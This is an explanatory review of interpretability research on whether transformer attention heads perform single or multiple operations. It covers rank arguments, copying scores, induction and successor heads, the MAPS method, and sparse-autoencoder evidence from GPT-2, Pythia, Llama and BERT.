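1. A head's QK and OV matrices have rank at most $d_{\text{head}}$.
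2. The head therefore reads and writes few directions.
3. Few directions carry few features.
4. Few features make one operation.

The rank limit is a theorem, but whether it leaves a head with "few" directions depends on what the head is compared with. Elhage and colleagues call a head's subspaces "comparatively small" next to the residual stream, but in the same paper they call heads "large", because a head has far more dimensions than it needs to pass on, say, whether a text is in the past or present tense. Luger and colleagues describe heads as "high rank" compared with neurons. Lee's measurements suggest that trained heads use much of the rank available to them.

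A component that uses few directions can still carry many features, so low rank does not guarantee simplicity. MLP neurons are the clearest example. Each one reads from one direction of the residual stream and writes to one direction, the fewest possible, yet *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* notes that a single neuron often responds to diverse inputs that seem unrelated.

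A head has even more room for this, because superposition lets thousands of features share 64 dimensions, as the random signatures for 50,000 tokens did. The head dimension mainly limits how many features can be present at once. If the features have random directions in 64 dimensions, 16 active features together add noise about half as large as any other feature's signal. Low rank therefore gives some reason to expect a head to handle few features at a time, but the head can still handle different ones in different contexts.

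A head that uses very few features can still perform more than one operation. In a hypothetical head with two dimensions, one could make verbs attend to nouns and copy whether the noun is plural, while the other could make closing brackets attend to opening brackets and copy the type of bracket. A researcher who tested this head only on novels would conclude that its single role is grammatical, and one who tested it only on computer code would conclude that it only matches brackets.

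Conversely, one operation can involve a very large number of features. Luger and colleagues studied a head that earlier work had described as selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions. None of its strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. It also acted in sentiment classification and in dialogue between two speakers, with different features active in each. In all of them, the head seemed to find content that the model had marked as relevant and copy it. The features for relevant content were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together.

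Luger and colleagues guess that this head performs one general operation rather than many that share a template. They are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and had no description precise enough to test on the rest. If they are right, the narrow key space contributes to simplicity here by removing feature differences that don't matter for the operation. But low rank only requires a head to ignore most directions. It doesn't determine which ones, so training could equally well keep directions that serve unrelated purposes.

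### Why unrelated operations can interfere

A better reason to expect specialised heads comes from the separation between the QK and OV matrices, which forces a head that promotes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" to promote "keep … in bay" as well. Elhage and colleagues compare a head's effect to a function of the form

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c),$$

where $a$ is the source token ("keep"), $b$ is the destination ("in" or "at") and $c$ is the continuation ("mind" or "bay"). The attention weight supplies $f_1$ and the OV matrix supplies $f_2$.

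Suppose that "in" and "at" each give "keep" an attention weight of 0.8, and that full attention to "keep" would add 2 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The head then adds the following amounts:

| Destination | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 1.6 (correct) | 1.6 (error) |
| "at" | 1.6 (error) | 1.6 (correct) |

Every row is the same pair of numbers multiplied by an attention weight, so this table has rank 1 for any head dimension. The correct table, with zeros in place of the errors, has rank 2. Widening the head to 768 dimensions would not remove the errors, but adding a second head would. One head could attend from "in" to "keep" and promote "mind", and the other could attend from "at" to "keep" and promote "bay". Training can therefore reduce the model's prediction error by giving the two operations to different heads.

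The head dimension matters to this argument mainly because it determines how many heads a model can have for a given number of weights. Narrower heads give the model more separate attention patterns, and so more opportunities to put different operations in different heads.

### How far the interference argument reaches

This kind of error occurs only when two operations require different outputs from the same source token. If one operation attends from "in" to "keep" and another from a closing bracket to an opening one, the OV matrix can give each source its own output. Luger and colleagues found a head with three seemingly unrelated behaviours, involving years, long words and line breaks, and these mostly use different source tokens.

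The QK matrix still has to prevent each destination from attending to another operation's source. A one-dimensional head can do this for two operations but not for three, just as it cannot make three tokens each attend mostly to themselves. A head with 64 dimensions can do it for many more operations.

Two operations in one head also compete when both apply at the same position, because attention weights sum to one. This is rare if the operations belong to different contexts. If each applies at 1 percent of positions, independently of the other, each conflicts with the other at only 1 percent of the positions where it applies.

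The interference argument therefore gives only limited support to the single-role claim. It implies that training strongly favors separating similar operations that share source tokens, but only weakly favors separating unrelated operations that rarely occur together. A model with more operations than heads could reduce its errors by combining unrelated operations in the same head.

A model can also avoid errors by spreading each operation over several heads. In the May 2023 notes, Anthropic trained small one-layer models on patterns like the "keep" example, in which one source token needs different outputs for different destinations. When there were more such patterns than heads, the models spread each pattern over at least two heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2023) showed that two heads can handle a large number of these patterns without error.

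In the solution for the "keep" example, one head always attends from "in" to itself and promotes "mind", and from "at" to itself and promotes "bay". The other head attends to "keep" if the text contains it, and then writes nothing. If "keep" is absent, this head attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of what the first head writes, so the two outputs cancel. The trained models did not divide the work this neatly, and each head handled a subset of the patterns.

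Heads can also share an operation that one of them could perform alone. In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a small model has to predict a token that depends on which two of four signal tokens appear in the text. One head with at least four dimensions can solve this task. Models with two heads of that size still split the task, with each head giving priority to different signal tokens.

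In a model with MLPs, a single head can avoid the error by leaving part of the work to the next MLP. The head copies "keep" to the position of "in", where the residual vector already represents "in", and the MLP combines the two to promote "mind". The head only has to move the verb, and the MLP stores which continuation goes with which preposition. Elhage and colleagues expected that other parts of larger models would hide such errors only partly. They did not measure how much the errors worsened the predictions of even their one-layer models, so it is unclear how strongly training pushes heads to separate their operations.

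## Heads identified with one recognisable operation

Researchers identify what a head does by looking at its attention patterns, by analysing its weights, or by removing or altering it and observing the result. Attention patterns show only where a head attends. The OV matrix shows what the head would move from each token, but not when it attends to that token. Interventions test, usually one task at a time, whether the model relies on the head.

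### Roles found in attention patterns

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, looked for the roles of attention heads in models that translate English into Russian, German or French. They concentrated on the encoder, which processes the English sentence and has 6 layers with 8 heads each. Unlike GPT-2's heads, the encoder's heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

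To rank the heads, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides the score of a predicted word among the components that contributed to it. In each layer, a few heads contributed far more than the rest. Voita and colleagues then looked at attention patterns, mainly those of the highly ranked heads, and saw three roles:

- A positional head gives its largest attention weight to the same relative position at least 90 percent of the time. In practice this is the previous or the next token.
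- A syntactic head gives its largest weight to a word in a particular grammatical relation to the current one, such as a verb's subject. Its accuracy must be at least 10 percent higher than that of a rule that always picks the most common distance for that relation.
- A rare-word head attends to the least frequent tokens in the sentence.

The comparison with a fixed distance matters because grammatically related words are often a fixed distance apart. The table gives the best head's accuracy for four relations in the English–Russian models, with the fixed-distance rule's accuracy in brackets. WMT is a standard collection of translated text, and OpenSubtitles consists of film and television subtitles.

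| From → to | WMT | OpenSubtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Verb → subject | 45% (35%) | 77% (45%) |
| Verb → object | 78% (41%) | 61% (46%) |
| Noun → adjective | 74% (72%) | 81% (80%) |
| Verb → adverb | 48% (46%) | 38% (33%) |

The best head for objects clearly follows grammar, but the best head for adjectives hardly beats the rule, because an adjective usually comes right before its noun. Even when a head beats the rule, grammar may describe its attention only part of the time. On WMT, the best head for finding subjects gives its largest weight to a word other than the subject in more than half of cases.

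Positional heads fit their description much better. They pass a 90 percent test on ordinary sentences, and their largest attention weight averages more than 0.8. The rare-word head falls in between. Every model had one in its first layer, and it ranked far above the other heads in that layer. In the subtitle model, it attended most to the rarest token in 66 percent of cases and to one of the two rarest in 83 percent. These figures exclude sentences containing only very common words.

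These tests don't measure what the heads copy. A head that always attends to the previous token could pass on that token's identity, its grammatical number or its topic, and later layers could use each of these for a different purpose. Several heads in one model can also share a positional pattern.

### Removing most of the heads

Voita and colleagues also tested whether the model needs the heads without a recognisable role. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and continued training the encoder with a penalty on open gates. Nearly all gates ended up fully open or fully closed, so the closed heads could be removed from the model.

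On WMT, removing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered the model's BLEU score by 0.15 points from 29.6. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. On subtitles, removing 44 of the 48 heads lowered the score by 0.25 points. Heads with positional and syntactic roles were removed last, and an encoder with 17 heads still had every role that the researchers had identified.

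This does not show that the other heads did nothing in the original model. The encoder kept training while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could take over work from the removed ones. Some of them did, with positional heads starting to track grammatical relations as well, and a few heads ended up with several roles. (The decoder, which produces the translation, stayed fixed so that the work could not move there.)

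Extra heads also seem to help during training. Voita and colleagues pruned the three types of attention in the WMT model from 48 heads each to 5, 9 and 12, and the pruned model scored 28.90. A model trained from scratch with the same number of heads of each type scored 28.41.

The pruning results are therefore evidence that the heads this model most needs tend to have attention patterns that a person can describe. They do not show how many roles the removed heads had.

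### The copying score

Elhage and colleagues measured copying from the weights alone. If a head copies, the matrix from attended tokens to logits, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, should have mostly positive eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The copying score summarises them in one number:

$$\text{copying score} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}.$$

The score is 1 if all the nonzero eigenvalues are positive and −1 if they are all negative. A random matrix scores close to 0 because its positive and negative eigenvalues are equally common. Some eigenvalues can be complex, but they come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the sum. The numerator also equals the sum of the matrix's diagonal, which is the total amount by which tokens raise their own logits.

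With a vocabulary of 50,000, computing these eigenvalues directly would be extremely slow. The low rank of the head provides a shortcut. Write the matrix as a product $AB$, where $A = W_U W_O$ is 50,000 by 64 and $B = W_V W_E$ is 64 by 50,000. If $ABv = \lambda v$ for some nonzero $\lambda$, multiplying both sides by $B$ gives

$$BA(Bv) = \lambda (Bv).$$

$Bv$ can't be zero, because then $\lambda v$ would be zero too. Every nonzero eigenvalue of $AB$ is therefore also an eigenvalue of $BA$, which is only 64 by 64. The remaining eigenvalues of the large matrix, at least 49,936 of them, are zero and do not affect the score.

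Take a head of dimension 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, "cat", "Cat" and "dog", with

$$A = \begin{bmatrix}1&0\\2&0\\0&-1\end{bmatrix},\quad B = \begin{bmatrix}1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix},\quad AB = \begin{bmatrix}1&1&0\\2&2&0\\0&0&-1\end{bmatrix},\quad BA = \begin{bmatrix}3&0\\0&-1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The columns of $AB$ correspond to attended tokens and the rows to logits. Attending to "cat" or "Cat" raises the logits of both, and attending to "dog" lowers the logit of "dog". The small matrix $BA$ has eigenvalues 3 and −1, so the copying score is $(3-1)/(3+1) = 0.5$. If attending to "dog" raised the logit of "dog" by 1 instead, the score would be 1, even though attending to "cat" would still raise the logit of "Cat" more than that of "cat".

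### Ten copying heads out of twelve

By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model without MLPs copy significantly. Elhage and colleagues also inspected the largest entries of the matrices by hand and reached the same conclusion. Typically, the OV matrix raises the probability of the attended token and, to a lesser extent, of similar tokens. The QK matrix makes the head attend only to tokens that could plausibly come next.

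Some heads seem to specialise partly in words that the tokeniser splits. The name "Ralph" is a single token when a space precedes it, but without the space, as after an opening quotation mark, it becomes two tokens, "R" and "alph". At "R", such a head attends to an earlier " Ralph" and predicts "alph". This is copying in a loose sense, because the head promotes a token that differs from the one it attends to.

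Elhage and colleagues did not regard the score as a precise definition of copying. Positive eigenvalues mean only that a matrix copies "on average", and the two-token example given earlier gets the maximum score of 1 even though its first token lowers its own logit. They tried other measures, such as how often a random token raises its own probability more than any other token's. These also indicated that the heads copy, but none seemed fully reliable.

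The copying score does not show whether each head has a single role. It weights directions by their eigenvalues, whether or not ordinary text uses them, and it ignores the attention pattern. Elhage and colleagues found skip-trigrams in the same model that are unrelated to copying. The copying label also fits ten heads, so it does not distinguish them from one another. To predict what one of these heads will do, a researcher must also know which tokens it attends to from each position.

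### How an induction head works

An induction head needs at least two layers, because it depends on a head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, with each word as one token. The model predicts "Potter" in four steps:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "Potter" attends to "Harry". It adds information to the residual vector of "Potter", which now records that the preceding token was "Harry".
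2. In the second layer, the induction head at the later "Harry" computes a query from that token.
3. The head's key at "Potter" comes from the information about the preceding token, so it matches the query, and the head attends to "Potter".
4. The OV matrix copies "Potter", which raises its logit as the next token.

If the current token has not appeared before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has little effect.

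The mathematics of the match follows from the two heads' matrices. When the previous-token head at position $j$ attends fully to position $j-1$, it adds $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}x_{j-1}$ to the residual vector there. The induction head's score for that position, before scaling, then includes the term

$$x_i^T\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, x_{j-1}.$$

The term compares the current token with the token before the source. For induction, the product of the two middle matrices must give high values when those tokens are the same.

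Elhage and colleagues tested this explanation by applying the same eigenvalue score to the matching matrix as well as to the OV matrix. All the induction heads in their two-layer model had extremely positive scores on both. The researchers had picked these heads for the large size of the product $W_{QK}W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$, but this did not guarantee positive scores, because a large product can have negative eigenvalues as easily as positive ones.

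A software bug affected the original measurement of how strongly the heads in the two layers interact. In the corrected version, the link to the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also use information from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The four steps above are therefore the simplest version of the mechanism, and trained heads can use a more complicated one.

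The evidence for induction is unusually good because the weights, the attention patterns and the behaviour on repeated random tokens all agree. It shows that induction heads can perform this operation and how they do it, but not how much of their effect on ordinary text comes from it. Induction also requires a pair of heads, since the second cannot find its target without the first.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that large models form many induction heads, but the evidence came later, when Olsson and colleagues (2022) found heads with similar attention patterns in larger models. This is weaker evidence than a mechanism derived from the weights, because several mechanisms could produce the same attention pattern.

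### How successor heads count

Successor heads turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) found them in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Successor heads showed no distinct change during training like the one Olsson and colleagues had linked to induction heads.

To find successor heads, Gould and colleagues used a version of the matrix from tokens to logits that first passes each token's embedding through the model's first MLP, since heads in later layers do not receive the bare embedding. They tested each head on eight sequences, including the numbers from 1 to 200, the days, the months and the letters. A head passes the test on "Monday" if it promotes "Tuesday" more than any other day. They counted a head as a successor head if it passed on more than half of all tokens.

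This definition is fairly lenient. It compares "Tuesday" only with the other days, so the head might promote some unrelated word more than "Tuesday". About two-thirds of the listed tokens are numbers, so a head that worked on numbers but not on days or months might still qualify.

The more convincing evidence concerns how one successor head in Pythia-1.4B works. Gould and colleagues trained two linear maps on the outputs of the first MLP. One extracts a token's place in its sequence, and the other extracts everything else, including the kind of sequence. Combining the place of one token with the kind of another gave the vector of the right token in every held-out case. The maps also worked for Roman numerals, which were not in the training data, except for I, V and X, which are also letters. For example, combining the place of "III" with the kind of "Monday" gave "Wednesday".

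Gould and colleagues then broke the vectors into features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few components. The features that mattered most for counting corresponded to last digits. A single feature was present in "2", "32", "172", "February", "second" and "twelve". To check this, they trained a linear classifier to recognise the last digit of numbers written in figures, and it also gave the right digit for 94 of 102 tokens from the other sequences.

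Editing these last-digit features could change the head's output. Replacing the feature for 5 with the one for 7 in the vector for "fifth" made the head promote "eighth" above the other ordinals. When the new digit was larger than the old one, the edits worked in 89 percent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53 percent for months. They usually failed when the new digit was smaller, because the head generally favours numbers above its input. For two-digit numbers, the result was often ten too high. The edits did not work for days or letters, so the last-digit features are only part of the explanation.

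This mechanism suggests how a narrow head can handle hundreds of tokens with one operation. If every token's vector is roughly the sum of its place in a sequence and the kind of sequence it belongs to, the OV matrix can move the place forward by one and leave the kind unchanged, so it doesn't have to store "Monday, Tuesday" and "January, February" as separate pairs. In that case, the operation is simple mostly because the first MLP gives different sequences a shared representation of order.

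Gould and colleagues also report an experiment in which successor heads were necessary for continuing numbered lists. The same Pythia head has other roles on ordinary text, such as completing acronyms, so a head with a clear mechanism for one operation may still perform others.

### Scoring every head against twenty relations

The copying score and the successor score each test for one operation. Elhelo and Geva (2024) generalised this approach in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* with a method called MAPS. They applied it to every head in six models, from GPT-2 XL with 1,200 heads to Llama-3.1 70B with 5,120.

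MAPS starts from lists of token pairs that express 20 relations in four categories: algorithmic (a word and its first letter), knowledge (a country and its capital), linguistic (an adjective and its comparative) and translation (an English word and its French or Spanish equivalent). For each head, it computes the matrix from tokens to logits, again usually with the first MLP included. The head's score for a relation is the share of pairs $(s,t)$ for which $t$ is among the $k$ tokens that the head promotes most when it attends to $s$.

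For most relations $k$ is 10, or 25 in the Llama models, which have larger vocabularies. Copying uses a stricter $k$ of 1 or 3. A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15 percent. In GPT-2 XL, for example, a head qualifies if the right capital is among its top ten tokens for at least seven of the 43 country–capital pairs.

Random matrices almost never reach that threshold, even though it sounds low. Elhelo and Geva generated as many random matrices as each model has heads, with the same average size and spread of entries. In five of the models, no random matrix qualified. In GPT-2 XL, five random matrices did, compared with 250 trained heads. Some trained heads score far above the threshold, and the best one for capitals in GPT-2 XL reaches 98 percent.

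The qualifying heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers. The table shows how many heads qualify for two of the relations, and the share of classified heads that fall into more than one of the four categories.

| Model | Name-copying heads | Country-to-capital heads | Classified heads in several categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 71 | 60 | 38% |
| Phi-2 | 25 | 17 | 29% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 27 | 26 | 20% |
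| Pythia 12B | 23 | 31 | 20% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3 | 5 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 14 | 26 | 11% |

The percentages in the last column leave out every head that matches no relation, which in GPT-2 XL means about 950 of 1,200. They also count categories rather than operations, so a head that maps countries to both their capitals and their languages falls into a single category. The percentages therefore do not establish that most heads have one role or that larger models have more specialised heads.

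Llama-3.1 8B is an exception to the trend with size, since its share is as low as the 70B model's. Elhelo and Geva suggest that grouped-query attention may be the cause. In both Llama models, heads in the same group often implement the same relation, even though each head has its own output matrix.

MAPS also detects suppression, where a head lowers the probability of the related token. Between 20 and 36 percent of the classified heads suppress at least one relation. Earlier work had found such heads in GPT-2 small, including two that lower the probability of names they attend to. McDougall and colleagues (2023) studied one head of this kind in detail and called its operation copy suppression. An OV matrix can easily implement this operation, since reversing the sign of a copying matrix turns copying into suppression.

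### Whether the scores predict behaviour

MAPS doesn't run text through the model, so Elhelo and Geva checked whether its scores match what heads do in practice. They gave the models short prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded which tokens each head promoted at the last word. They then computed the same kind of score from these tokens and compared it with the MAPS score across heads.

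When each head was forced to attend only to the last word, the correlation in Llama-3.1 8B was between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations. Some agreement is unsurprising because the head applies the same OV matrix in both cases. This version mainly tests whether the embedding is a good substitute for the vector the head actually receives.

Letting the heads attend freely makes the test harder, because a head that can copy a token may not attend to it. In Llama-3.1 8B, most correlations changed little, but the one for a word's last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36. In Pythia 6.9B, the correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.62 for name copying and from 0.88 to 0.45 for general copying.

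Elhelo and Geva also removed the heads with the highest scores for a relation and tested the model on a task that requires that relation. For comparison, they removed the same number of other heads, chosen at random.

| Model | Task | Heads removed | Accuracy before | High-scoring heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | Country to capital | 75 | 97% | 0% | 95% |
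| Pythia 12B | Adjective to comparative | 150 | 91% | 20% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Country to capital | 118 | 84% | 29% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Country to language | 133 | 96% | 90% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Noun to pronoun | 154 | 98% | 98% | 98% |

In Pythia 12B, the high-scoring heads clearly matter for the tasks that MAPS associates with them. In Llama-3.1 70B, the effect of removing such heads varies, and removing 154 of them did not change performance on the pronoun task. Other parts of the model must be able to perform that task.

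These experiments test groups of heads rather than individual ones. The capitals experiment in Pythia 12B removed 75 heads, though only 31 reach the 15 percent threshold. The experiments also don't rule out other uses for the heads. Removing the capital heads left accuracy on two other tasks unchanged at about 90 percent, but removing the comparative heads lowered accuracy on unrelated tasks from 92 to 63 percent.

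### Describing heads without a list of relations

A fixed list of relations misses any operation left off it, so Elhelo and Geva added a second procedure. For each of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, they selected the 30 tokens whose vectors the OV matrix lengthens by the largest factor. They then listed the five tokens that the head promotes most for each of these 30, and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to describe any pattern.

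GPT-4o described a pattern for 62 percent of the heads. The share was 60 to 96 percent in the middle and upper layers. One Pythia head maps periods of time to longer ones, such as "week" to "month" and "month" to "year". Another maps historical figures to dates, such as "Roosevelt" to 1943 and "Napoleon" to 1800. A GPT-2 XL head maps terms from science fiction and fantasy to other terms from the same fictional world.

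Five graduate students checked GPT-4o's descriptions for 272 randomly chosen heads. GPT-4o was right about whether a head had a pattern in 80 percent of cases. In most of the other cases, it had described a pattern that the students could not see. Correcting for these errors lowers the share of heads with a visible pattern from 62 percent to about 47 percent.

A pattern in 30 tokens is also a small basis for a claim about a head's role. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and the procedure picks those on which the head acts most strongly, even if they are rare in text. An earlier method instead selected the largest entries of the whole matrix, and in GPT-2 XL the two selections overlap by only 1 percent on average. A researcher using the earlier method would look at different evidence for the same head and might give it a different name.

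MAPS can only express operations as pairs of tokens, so it misses positional heads and heads that move abstract features for later layers to use. This may be why it finds so little in early layers. It also does not analyse the QK matrix, so it cannot predict when a head will use the mappings MAPS finds.

### How the search affects the result

Researchers found most of the heads with well-understood roles by looking for those roles. Gould and colleagues studied in detail the head with the highest successor score in Pythia-1.4B. Voita and colleagues derived their three roles mainly from heads they had already ranked as important. Choosing heads this way is a reasonable way to show that an operation exists, but it does not show how common such heads are.

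Narrow prompts add another selection effect. In 2023, Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences with the right person's name and found three main heads that copy names. Elhelo and Geva scored all the heads in that model and found 21 more name-copying heads. Wang and colleagues had classed six of these as backups, which contribute when the main heads are missing, but the other fifteen were new. In GPT-2 medium, Elhelo and Geva's method, MAPS, found 31 name-copying heads and 15 capital heads beyond those that earlier task studies had identified.

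Head 11 in layer 8, one of the additional heads in GPT-2 small, copies 88 percent of names when judged by its weights. It promoted the name in only 23 percent of cases when the prompt was "This is a document about" followed by a name, but in 92 percent when the prompt gave examples of names that repeat. The head's attention to the name depended on the context, so a study that used only the first prompt would have missed most of its copying.

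Narrow prompts can also make a head look simpler than it is. All five of the name-copying and name-suppressing heads that Wang and colleagues described also qualify for other relations in MAPS, which a test containing only names cannot reveal. Such a test also cannot show whether copying names is one case of a broader operation. Luger and colleagues suspected a broader operation in the head that earlier work had linked to multiple-choice questions.

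Scoring every head removes the bias in the choice of heads, but the labels still depend on which relations researchers choose. If the list contained only capitals, every classified head in GPT-2 XL would appear to have one operation. Adding relations to the list can increase but never decrease the number of operations a head appears to have.

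## Heads that perform several operations

### The other jobs of a successor head

Gould and colleagues closely studied one successor head, head 0 in layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B. Succession, such as turning "Monday" into "Tuesday", explains less than half of what this head contributes on ordinary text. They drew 128 random passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, a public collection of training text, and tested at each position whether the head's direct effect on the logits helped to predict the next token. They ablated the head by replacing its output with its average, then examined the positions where this raised the loss. Separately, they examined the "winning cases", where ablating this head lowered the correct token's logit more than ablating any other head did.

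They sorted the positions by comparing the correct next token with the tokens that the head attended to most:

- **Succession:** one of the five most-attended tokens belongs to a known sequence, such as the months, and the next token is its successor.
- **Acronyms:** the next token is an acronym whose last letter is the first letter of the most-attended token. For example, the head attends to "Defense" and the next token is "OSD".
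- **Copying:** the next token has already occurred and is among the five most-attended tokens.
- **Greater-than:** the next token comes later in a sequence than one of the five most-attended tokens but is not its successor, as when the head attends to "first" and "third" follows.

Succession accounts for 38.2 percent of the total reduction in loss, and cases that fit no rule for 28.7 percent. Acronyms, copying and greater-than make up the remaining third. Succession is also the most common behaviour in the winning cases, where copying is negligible. These figures are rough because the rules depend on which token came next, not on which tokens the head promoted, so some matches may be coincidences.

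Succession alone accounts for too little of this head's behaviour to make it a single-role head. Succession and greater-than could reasonably count as one operation, since the head's OV matrix favours later members of a sequence in general. Acronyms are harder to include, because completing "Microsoft Test Manager (" with "MT" does not involve choosing a later member of a sequence. The head is therefore multi-role, which the literature usually calls polysemantic.

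The combination surprised Gould and colleagues because a successor and an acronym can both fit at the same position. After "the First Limited Corporation," for instance, a text could continue with "Second" or "FLC". The paper does not measure how often such conflicts occur.

*A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* describes another head with several roles, in a model that predicts repeated argument names in the documentation of Python functions. The head attends roughly to the previous token in one part of the prompt and acts as an induction head in another. The researchers then classified about 5 million rows of the head's attention patterns on 5,000 prompts from the training data, and found many other simple behaviours. Similarly, Luger and colleagues found their three seemingly unrelated behaviours in a head that an earlier study had described as computing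 the width of a line of text.

### Sparse autoencoders

These are individual heads that happened to attract attention. To estimate how common multi-role heads are, researchers need a way to list what every head writes without deciding in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders, which Gould and colleagues used to find the last-digit features, can provide such a list. Such a network rebuilds each activation vector $z$ as

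$$z \approx b + \sum_i f_i(z)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(z) \ge 0.$$

The vector $b$ and the directions $d_i$ are the same for every input, and only the strengths $f_i(z)$ vary. The network has many more directions than $z$ has dimensions, but training penalises active directions, so only a few strengths are above zero for any one vector. Each direction is a candidate feature, and researchers interpret it by reading the passages where it is most active. The method suits superposition because the directions can overlap, but they are not guaranteed to match the units the model uses.

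Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one autoencoder for each of GPT-2 small's 12 attention layers. The one for layer 5 has more than 44,000 features. Depending on the layer, an average of 3 to 21 features are active at a time. To test the reconstructions, the researchers substituted them for the real activations, which preserved 76 to 99 percent of the improvement in loss that a layer provides compared with setting its output to zero. They inspected 30 random features per layer and could interpret about 80 percent of them.

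### Ten features for each of 144 heads

The autoencoders work on the results of all twelve heads in a layer, joined into one vector before the output matrix is applied, so a feature direction consists of twelve slices of 64 numbers, one for each head. Kissane and colleagues measured a head's share of a feature as the length of its slice divided by the sum of all twelve lengths. If one head's slice has length 0.8, another's has length 0.6 and the rest are zero, the shares of those two heads are 57 and 43 percent.

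For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, Krzyzanowski inspected the ten features in which that head had the largest share. In head 4.11 (head 11 of layer 4), all ten fit a previous-token head. The features of head 7.5 covered many topics, with some groupings such as family relationships. All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads. Kissane and colleagues inferred from this that about 90 percent of the heads perform at least two different tasks.

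They checked one head without using autoencoders. The top features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also predicts the characters that follow "pic.twitter.com/". They wrote artificial prompts for both tasks and ablated each head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating head 10.2 affected the loss most on both tasks. This confirms that the head matters for two seemingly unrelated tasks, but it does not show how it performs them or how typical it is of the other 129.

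### Does the 90 percent figure hold?

Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't prove that a head has a single role, because a head whose top ten features are related may have other roles among its lower-ranked features. If so, the true share of multi-role heads would be higher than 90 percent, and they write "at least 90%" in their abstract. But they also mention that some features may be artefacts of the autoencoder and that some patterns may not be apparent from ten features. These errors would make the true share lower, so the estimate is not a lower bound.

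The requirement that all ten features be related is also strict. Heads 0.5 and 3.0 are recognisable duplicate-token heads, which respond when the current token has appeared before, but only nine of head 0.5's features and eight of head 3.0's fit this description. Taken literally, the rule excludes both heads.

A more basic problem is that a head's share of a feature depends only on the autoencoder's weights, not on how often the feature is active. One operation might account for 95 percent of a head's effect, and the head could still have ten unrelated features at the top of its list if those features are rare but come almost entirely from that head. The inspection is good evidence that most heads can write unrelated things, but it doesn't refute the single-role claim. That would require showing that no single operation explains most of a head's effect on ordinary text.

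Whether features look related also depends on which operations the person inspecting them already knows. The autoencoders found hundreds of features for induction alone, each for a different predicted token, such as "'board' is next by induction". Someone who had never heard of induction heads might see only unrelated words. Other heads may perform equally general operations that nobody has described yet.

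Kissane and colleagues found an example of this in a well-studied head. When a sentence introduces John and Mary and then has John hand something to someone, GPT-2 small names Mary as the recipient. In Wang and colleagues' account of this task, head 8.6 helps by stopping a later head from attending to the repeated name. Kissane and colleagues found that head 8.6 lowered the later head's attention to the name after "and" when that name was the repeated one, as expected, but raised it when that name was the correct answer. Eight pairs of features explained 62 percent of the variance in this part of the score. A single description covers both effects, though they sound like two operations. The head adjusts attention to the name after "and" depending on whether the repeated name came before or after that word.

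Two heads can also fit the same label but act under different conditions, which the label does not specify. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5. On repeated random tokens, head 5.5 shows strong induction even when only one preceding token matches, with an average attention of about 0.7 on the predicted token. Head 5.1 scores below 0.3 in that case but above 0.7 when at least two tokens match. When one token was changed in real passages with a longer match, so that only the last token still matched, head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

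The remaining heads may not all perform several operations. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) points out that a head that looks uninterpretable may perform several operations or only part of one that is spread over several heads. These cases are hard to tell apart in natural language because the underlying features are unknown. The ranking that Kissane and colleagues used favours features that come mainly from one head, so it provides little evidence about features that several heads share.

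### Overlapping roles in BERT

Attention patterns also suggest that many heads have several roles, but here the roles themselves can overlap. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, tested every head of a BERT model for four roles: attending to nearby tokens, to grammatically related words, to tokens in the same sentence, and to the special tokens that BERT uses as delimiters. For each role they computed

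$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{average attention weight on the role's target tokens}}{\text{average attention weight on all tokens}}.$$

In a text of 20 tokens, a head that gives 80 percent of its attention to five nearby tokens scores $0.16 / 0.05 = 3.2$ for the local role. A head qualified for a role if its average score over 1,000 texts was significantly above 3. The researchers ran each test separately, so a head could qualify for several roles.

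The researchers repeated this for four versions of the model, each trained further on a different language task. On average, 73 percent of heads were delimiter heads and only 9 percent had no role. Between 42 and 89 percent of the grammatical heads, depending on the task, were also local heads. When the researchers divided the roles more finely, into nine, one head in layer 7 had eight of the nine.

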